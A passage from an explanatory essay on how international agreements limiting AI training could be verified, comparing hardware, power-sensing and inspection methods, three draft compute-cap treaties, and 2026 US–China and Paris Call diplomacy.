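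*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) compared ten ways of detecting forbidden training runs and data centres. The researchers concluded that inspectors visiting a data centre would probably need activity logs on the chips to detect a forbidden run. Without logs, inspectors could count the hardware and read the developer's records, but the developer might have falsified them.

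*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper written mostly at RAND, draws on 18 interviews with experts to describe six "layers" of verification that could back one another up. Each layer might eventually be enough to verify compliance on its own.

| Layer | How it works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips log traces of their own work | Rivals may not trust the suppliers, and owners may have to replace insecure chips |
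| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
| Physical sensors | Power meters show how much work the chips did, and trusted computers repeat samples of it | Somebody has to make and install the sensors and build the trusted computers |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations in confidence | A small, loyal team may keep quiet |
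| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Some people lie well |
| Intelligence agencies | Governments spy on one another | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Shavit's design belongs mainly in the top row. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues that adding new features to AI chips would raise serious problems. Companies such as Nvidia and Huawei might have to take part, and the new chips would take several years to make up much of the world's computing power. Nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so a rival government could never be sure that the feature did only what its maker promised.

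Some chips already support confidential computing. The H100, for example, can keep a program and its data in a protected area that even the machine's owner cannot read, and can prove to an outsider which program ran. But according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the feature did not yet work across several GPUs at once. A frontier training run uses thousands of GPUs, so for now the feature is better suited to small checks than to verifying a whole run.

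Harack and colleagues therefore see more promise in separate devices outside the chips. These do not need the most advanced manufacturing, and rivals could build them together or test the finished devices without damaging them. Harack and colleagues estimate that a focused effort might produce and install such devices within months. Cankaya goes further and would give up on building processors that both sides would trust. He notes that nuclear arms control researchers tried for three decades to build such electronics and managed only extremely simple ones.

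*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device of this type, which sits on a data centre's connection to the outside world. Cankaya's plan builds on it:

1. The device hashes everything that enters or leaves, and only the hashes go to the Verifier.
2. The operator keeps the original data and declares which work produced it.
3. The Verifier picks hashes at random, and the operator loads the matching data into an isolated room of computers inside its own data centre.
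4. At least three sets of computers, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, repeat the declared calculation.
5. If they agree, a short verdict leaves the room, and both sides see it.

The plan needs no new chips, but nobody has built the complete system. Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than a tenth of the hardware it monitors. The plan is better suited to monitoring finished models in use than to monitoring training, because a chatbot's questions and answers are small, while chips in a training run exchange enormous amounts of data with one another. To monitor training, the Verifier has to enclose the whole cluster or tap the much faster links inside it.

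Zero-knowledge proofs might one day make the isolated room unnecessary. They let a developer prove mathematically that it ran a calculation correctly without revealing the data. But Cankaya cites an experiment in which an A100 took 803 seconds to prove one pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters, while the same chip could run the pass itself in about half a second.

Even a good system will sometimes report a mismatch, which may be caused by cheating, a software bug or a single corrupted bit. The agreement will soon collapse if the Verifier treats every error as a violation, but forgiving errors too readily lets cheats pass off violations as mistakes. Cankaya recalls the mistaken American claims about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction and wants both sides to agree beforehand on how to investigate mismatches.

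### Accounting for every hour

Inspectors may be able to check a limit on compute without knowing what each chip calculated. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre's owner shows that its declared work leaves too few unexplained chip-hours for a forbidden run. At 35% of peak speed, 10,000 H100s perform about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. If the limit is 10^25 FLOP, their owner has to account for a little under two-thirds of the chips' time. An owner of a million H100s would have to account for more than 99.6% of it, so the largest companies would need the most exact records.

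Scher and Thiergart also suggest making large training runs physically impractical. The chips in each group of, say, 128 could have fast links to one another but only a slow connection to the outside. They could still serve customers, because text passes easily through a slow connection, but they could not efficiently exchange with other groups the corrections that a larger training run requires. Inspectors would have to check the cables but not see any code.

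Cankaya thinks a compute total, or a count of the time spent on training, is too coarse for the agreements he expects. These might ban certain uses of a model or allow only approved models to run, and the Verifier would then need evidence of individual calculations. His objection applies less to a simple limit on training, which most of the 2023 calls asked for.

### Recognising training from its power use

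Training also makes the chips' electricity use rise and fall in a regular cycle as they work out corrections, exchange them, update the parameters and start again. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a detector that looks for this pattern with a power meter outside the chips. Within a day, it catches most attempts to hide a long training run among declared work, although one kind of disguise makes it less effective.

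Two earlier teams taught software to recognise training from examples, with 97% and 98% accuracy. Both found that it did worse against some disguises it had not seen before, and in one case it caught only 43%. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead taught a detector only what permitted work looks like and had it flag everything else. He clamped a sensor to the power supply of a single H200, a newer relative of the H100, and recorded 23.4 hours of work by a small language model. Of the training episodes he hid among permitted work, the detector caught all 188 that he scored, with a typical delay of three seconds.

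This is an impressive result for one chip, but the detector also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to combine the signals from many chips. The method also depends on an initial recording that contains only permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model during that recording, the detector may later miss hidden training without any sign that it is failing. Kimpson did not test the method against an operator who adjusts the disguise until it works.

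A sensor like this could help enforce a halt to training. It reveals nothing about a run's data or purpose, so a government that allows some training would still need something like Shavit's transcripts.

### What inspectors could use now

Researchers broadly agree on which methods are ready. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if countries let them in. They found that the vast majority of the approaches they reviewed needed years of research. Wasil and colleagues point out that governments already use whistleblowers, satellites, customs data and financial records for similar purposes. Baker and colleagues also consider whistleblower programmes ready. They expect that a determined state could get around the chip features and outside devices until researchers make substantial progress.

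Harack and colleagues judged in July 2025 that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately chose assumptions that make verification harder, namely that developers can spread training over many sites with little loss and that algorithms improve quickly. They also warned that nothing would happen without political will.

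Cankaya wrote in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* in 2026 that researchers had mostly agreed on a basic version to build first, with devices that operators can add to existing data centres and a separate cluster for checking samples. Participants at the *AViD Workshop 2026* thought current methods could prove which version of a model is running. Companies also have reason to want this because it would help them detect tampering, and Anthropic has promised a prototype. Such proof would let an auditor confirm that customers are using the model that passed a safety test, but it would not reveal a second model being trained elsewhere.

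An agreement made today would have to rely mainly on human inspectors. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes giving inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips at first, while engineers develop tamper-resistant monitoring that needs fewer visits.

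## Draft treaties built on a limit on training compute

Some of the people who still wanted a halt after 2023 have tried to write a rule that inspectors could check. Andrea Miotti, who worked at the AI company Conjecture and the campaign group Control AI, finished *Taking control* (2023) in time for the Bletchley Park summit. It called for a worldwide cap on training compute, and his *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) put the cap into legal language a month later. In June 2025, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) described a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that governments could use to stop large training runs. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the longest draft that November, two months after Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

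| | Miotti (2023) | Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025) | Scher and colleagues (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute limits | Ban above 10^24 FLOP; proof of safety above 10^21 | None chosen; 10^25 FLOP as an example | Ban above 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for further training of an existing model; permission needed above 10^22 |
| Clusters covered | "Large concentrations" of advanced chips | None chosen; 10^20 FLOP per second (about 100,000 H100s) as an example | More than 16 H100-equivalents |
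| Who must register | Governments, for the hardware on their territory | Chipmakers, chip owners and large cloud customers | Governments, for every covered cluster |
| Who inspects | An agency that members promise to negotiate | An international body, national regulators and certified auditors | American and Chinese inspectors, with a joint technical body |
| What happens to violators | Members report them to the UN Security Council | Fines, lost licences, seized chips and export bans | Sanctions, loss of hardware and, as a last resort, sabotage or military action |
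| How the limits change | Yearly conference in Geneva, later the agency | Expert panel, guided by tests of new models | Technical body can act at once, but needs American and Chinese approval after 30 days |

### A ban at 10^24 FLOP

Miotti set his limit at "around the size of ChatGPT". The pause letter would have let labs go as far as GPT-4, which took about 20 times as much compute as ChatGPT. Miotti's treaty also requires governments to prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of systems above the limit, with no exception for existing ones, so taken literally it would have made GPT-4 illegal.

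Developers could train a model using between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP if they first proved that it would be safe. But Miotti concedes that AI experts do not know how to prove this. A strict regulator would therefore have to refuse every run above 10^21 FLOP, an amount of computation that three gaming cards could perform in 90 days.

A company could also dispute whether its operations count toward the limit, because the treaty defines a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers and developers mostly train with shorter ones. Scher and colleagues avoid this by counting the 16-bit equivalent or the total number of operations, whichever is higher.

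Like Yudkowsky, Miotti wants a worldwide ban that includes armed forces, has no end date and becomes stricter as algorithms improve, but he leaves out the tracking of every GPU and the air strikes. The only exception to his ban is a consortium with a monopoly on advanced AI, a single secure laboratory that he, Hausenloy and Dennis describe in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023). A shared laboratory would ease the fear that one country is getting ahead, but it would eventually build the systems that Yudkowsky thought nobody could build safely.

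OpenAI's leaders had asked for an inspectorate, but the treaty only commits governments to negotiate one. Until one is agreed, governments would report their own hardware. They would also practise for emergencies, for example by having OpenAI withdraw ChatGPT for a few minutes. Miotti hoped that most of the major AI powers would sign within a year of the Bletchley Park summit, but none did.

### Chips with a compute allowance

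Al Ramiah and colleagues, one of whom belongs to the campaign group PauseAI, focus on how a pause would work and leave the limit to others. They prefer a compute threshold to a test of dangerous abilities because a test can miss dangers that nobody has thought of. Tests would still help experts revise the threshold. If a new model matched an older one's scores with half the compute, the experts would know to lower the limit.

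Their most unusual proposal is "offline licensing". Each chip would have an allowance of FLOP, count its own operations, and stop or slow down when it had used up the allowance. The owner would then need a new licence, which could arrive on a storage device if the chip had no internet connection. To impose a pause, the regulator would stop issuing licences.

Suppose a licence allows each H100 to perform 10^21 FLOP, which takes about 33 days at 35% of peak speed. A company with 10,000 chips can then perform 10^25 FLOP before it needs new licences, and a company with 100,000 chips can perform 10^26. The licences therefore limit a training run only if the regulator also knows how many chips work together. Chips that run models for customers would use up their allowances too, so the regulator would have to renew licences constantly for ordinary businesses.

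Al Ramiah and colleagues think manufacturers could add licensing to existing chips within a year through a firmware update, but a well-funded owner might tamper with it or forge licences. Hardware that resists tampering would take several years.

They also suggest quotas on the production of AI chips, like the American quotas for controlled drugs. The main calls of 2023 had not included such quotas. Sastry and colleagues consider limits on yearly output one of the simpler ways to slow AI, but say they would probably raise the price of compute, which would most hurt those who already struggle to afford it.

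The Pause Button keeps the pause letter's aim of a temporary halt and extends the letter's request to track large pools of computing power. Like Miotti's plan, it does not cover gaming computers or provide for the use of force.

### The agreement against premature superintelligence

Scher and colleagues set their main limit slightly below the compute of models near the frontier in mid-2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 with 3 × 10^24 FLOP. At $5.60 an hour for each H100, a run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $4.5 million, so the ban would affect many more companies than the pause letter did. Between 50 and 100 existing models already exceeded the limit, and people could keep using them. The separate limit of 10^23 FLOP is meant to prevent large modifications.

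If a company wanted to train a small translation model with 5 × 10^22 FLOP, it would need permission:

1. Its government reports the planned run to the Coalition Technical Body, which administers the agreement, and gives the staff supervised access to the code and training data.
2. An American and a Chinese inspector come to the data centre and check that the code uses only methods on an approved list. Either of them can refuse.
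3. If both approve in writing, the company starts training. The technical body can ask for copies of the unfinished model and halt the run if the model shows worrying abilities.
4. The body may test the finished model to see whether the compute limits need to fall.

Each country would have 120 days to bring every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into a declared facility and register the type, number, location and serial numbers of its chips. It would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working ones until officials certified their destruction. Factories that nobody could monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

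Owners of declared clusters would accept continuous checks on how they used them. If the available methods could not rule out forbidden training, the owners would have to switch the chips off. This rule would let inspectors enforce the limit before their technology is finished, but it would be very expensive for the owners.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals, but it would still be hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues expect governments to find sites with 100,000 chips easily and sites with 10,000 fairly easily. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and think clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

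The limit also leaves a gap, because someone could download an existing model and train it further than the agreement allows on a cluster too small to require registration. Under the draft's assumptions, 16 H100s would need two years to perform 10^24 FLOP, which makes secretly training a large new model impractical, but only about 73 days to perform 10^23 FLOP.

This draft is the closest to Yudkowsky's essay. It has no end date, permits force and covers military data centres, though with less intrusive checks at sensitive sites. It sets a number for his compute ceiling and replaces his register of all GPUs with the 16-chip rule. Scher and colleagues think the halt may have to last for decades, whereas the pause letter asked for at least six months.

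### Why the agreement also bans research

The main reason is algorithmic progress, which Scher and colleagues put at threefold each year. To keep the same protection after *t* years, inspectors would have to shrink the largest unmonitored cluster at the same rate:

largest unmonitored cluster = 16 H100s ÷ 3^*t*

The limit would be 0.6 of an H100 after three years and a single RTX 4090 gaming card after a little more than four. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

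Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind current language models, reduced the compute required by a factor of about seven on its own. Researchers might also discover an approach that differs from today's neural networks and needs far less compute from the start.

The agreement would therefore restrict work on more efficient training of general-purpose models, on training outside monitored sites, and on better AI chips or ways of making them. Members would have to stop anyone from funding, teaching or publishing the prohibited parts of this work. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would remain legal. American and Chinese officials could interview former AI researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in organisations they considered risky.

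Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments could probably keep track of that many people. They acknowledge that a small group developing a new method on ordinary computers would be much harder to detect. The ban has to be nearly complete to work for long. For the largest unmonitored cluster to stay above one gaming card for 20 years, annual progress would have to slow from threefold to about 1.26-fold.

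Censorship of research also has a mixed history. Scher and colleagues cite American restrictions on cryptography, which lasted until 1996, as a precedent, but the attempt to restrict RSA encryption failed. American courts have never settled whether the government may keep privately developed nuclear information secret. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case.

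A ban on research by humans may no longer be enough either. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models could not yet contribute much to building superintelligence. They warned that if this changed, inspectors would have to control how people used finished models as well as how they trained new ones. By November 2026, Anthropic was delaying the use of its newest models in research on their successors. A government that adopted the agreement now would probably need both kinds of control from the start.

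### Would the United States and China join?

Neither the United States nor China could achieve much by stopping alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, another developer might catch up in a couple of years.

Scher and colleagues argue that leaders who understood the danger would agree to stop, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction should persuade them. But they write that "there is not yet political will to implement this agreement", and Al Ramiah and colleagues likewise do not assume it exists. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with information exchanges and other trust-building measures, then adding restrictions in stages.

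Both countries would have to reveal a great deal. The United States has most of the world's AI chips, so it would have to open far more sites to inspection than China, along with the code and data of companies that compete with Chinese firms. China would have to disclose how many AI chips its factories can make. It would also have to register smuggled Nvidia chips, whose serial numbers could help American investigators identify the smugglers.

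The agreement is weak when the United States or China suspects the other of hiding a site. Inspecting a suspected site requires the unanimous consent of an Executive Council whose first members are those two countries, so either could veto an inspection on its own territory. Intelligence agencies and permanent inspectors at declared sites would still provide some evidence. A member that believed it had credible evidence could use force as a last resort without the council's prior approval, even though it would need that approval for an inspection.

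### Who would gain from a freeze?

Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead in AI among the drawbacks of their plan. The freeze might preserve more of that lead than they suggest. American companies could keep running models that their Chinese rivals would no longer be allowed to match. The ban on research into better chips would also protect Nvidia's and TSMC's advantage, and the United States could use its veto to stop other members from selling chipmaking machines to China.

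In return, China would get better access to AI chips, because members would normally approve chip sales to one another. This would largely reverse the American export controls. The Chinese government would have to decide whether that access, and protection from an American superintelligence, made up for a lasting second place.

Companies that already own large models would be safe from new competitors, but they would lose the growth they had built their data centres for. Under Miotti's treaty, they would also lose the models. Countries without large models could use existing ones and train smaller ones, but they would have little influence over the rules because the council could amend the agreement without any other member's vote.

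A country that did not join could keep its existing chips, at least for a time, and recruit researchers who had lost their jobs because of the ban. Members would refuse to sell it more chips, though they might let it rent monitored ones. Miotti also proposes sanctions, and Al Ramiah and colleagues propose cutting off violators from chip design software and firmware updates. Scher and colleagues propose measures up to attacking the data centres of a country that tried to build superintelligence.

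Members could leave only after 12 months' notice, during which they would have to surrender or disable their large clusters and chipmaking equipment. Neither the United States nor China seems likely to do this voluntarily, especially if it was leaving because it no longer trusted the other.

### Polling on a "global watchdog"

Miotti cites opinion polls to show that the public supported his proposals. In a British poll from 2023, 78% of respondents supported creating a "global watchdog" to regulate powerful AI, and 74% wanted the government to prevent AI from "reaching superhuman capabilities". Control AI, Miotti's own organisation, commissioned the poll from YouGov.

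The paper does not print the full questions, so readers cannot tell whether the respondents heard any arguments against a watchdog or learned what it would do. None of the results Miotti reports is about a limit on compute, and someone who wants a watchdog might well object to a treaty that bans GPT-4. The summary also lists the 78% among figures for "the British and American public", although it comes only from the British poll.

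Polls of Americans by the AI Policy Institute found that 82% preferred to slow down AI development and 8% to speed it up. Together, the polls are reasonable evidence that people in both countries were worried and wanted stricter rules, but they give little indication of which of the three drafts people would accept, or what they would give up for it.

### The Paris Call and the talks between Trump and Xi

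Governments have so far agreed to much less. On 9 November 2026, the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris Call, as did ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, according to a Turkish-language report by Anadolu Ajansı (2026). The United States and China did not sign, though the declaration remains open to others. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) begins with a shared interest in AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all".

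The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and ways to shut AI systems down, but set no common limits on risk. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the declaration was too weak. The Netherlands could restrict the supply of AI chips more than most countries because ASML is based there, but signing the declaration did not commit it to any limit on what anyone may train.

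Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI at three summits in 2026. At the first, in Beijing in May, they signed nothing on AI (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). Their governments held a first AI dialogue in September, while Trump publicly rejected guardrails (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). At the White House that month, Xi urged that AI remain under human control, and Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, 2026, *'Under human control'*).

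The two leaders nevertheless agreed to set up a channel for AI safety. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that, according to the White House, they also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". This could confuse any later negotiation, because Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, while the leaders may also use the word for ordinary chatbots.

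Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI in Shenzhen on 19 November and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The United States had tightened its restrictions on chip exports to China just before the meeting. American officials later said both leaders wanted humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but neither government explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

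The safety channel resembles the hotlines that Scher and colleagues recommend as preparation for an agreement, and Miotti's treaty also includes a hotline. Scher and colleagues also want countries with substantial AI industries to share the locations of their large data centres. Washington and Beijing would find that much harder to accept than a hotline, which does not require either government to reveal where its chips are.
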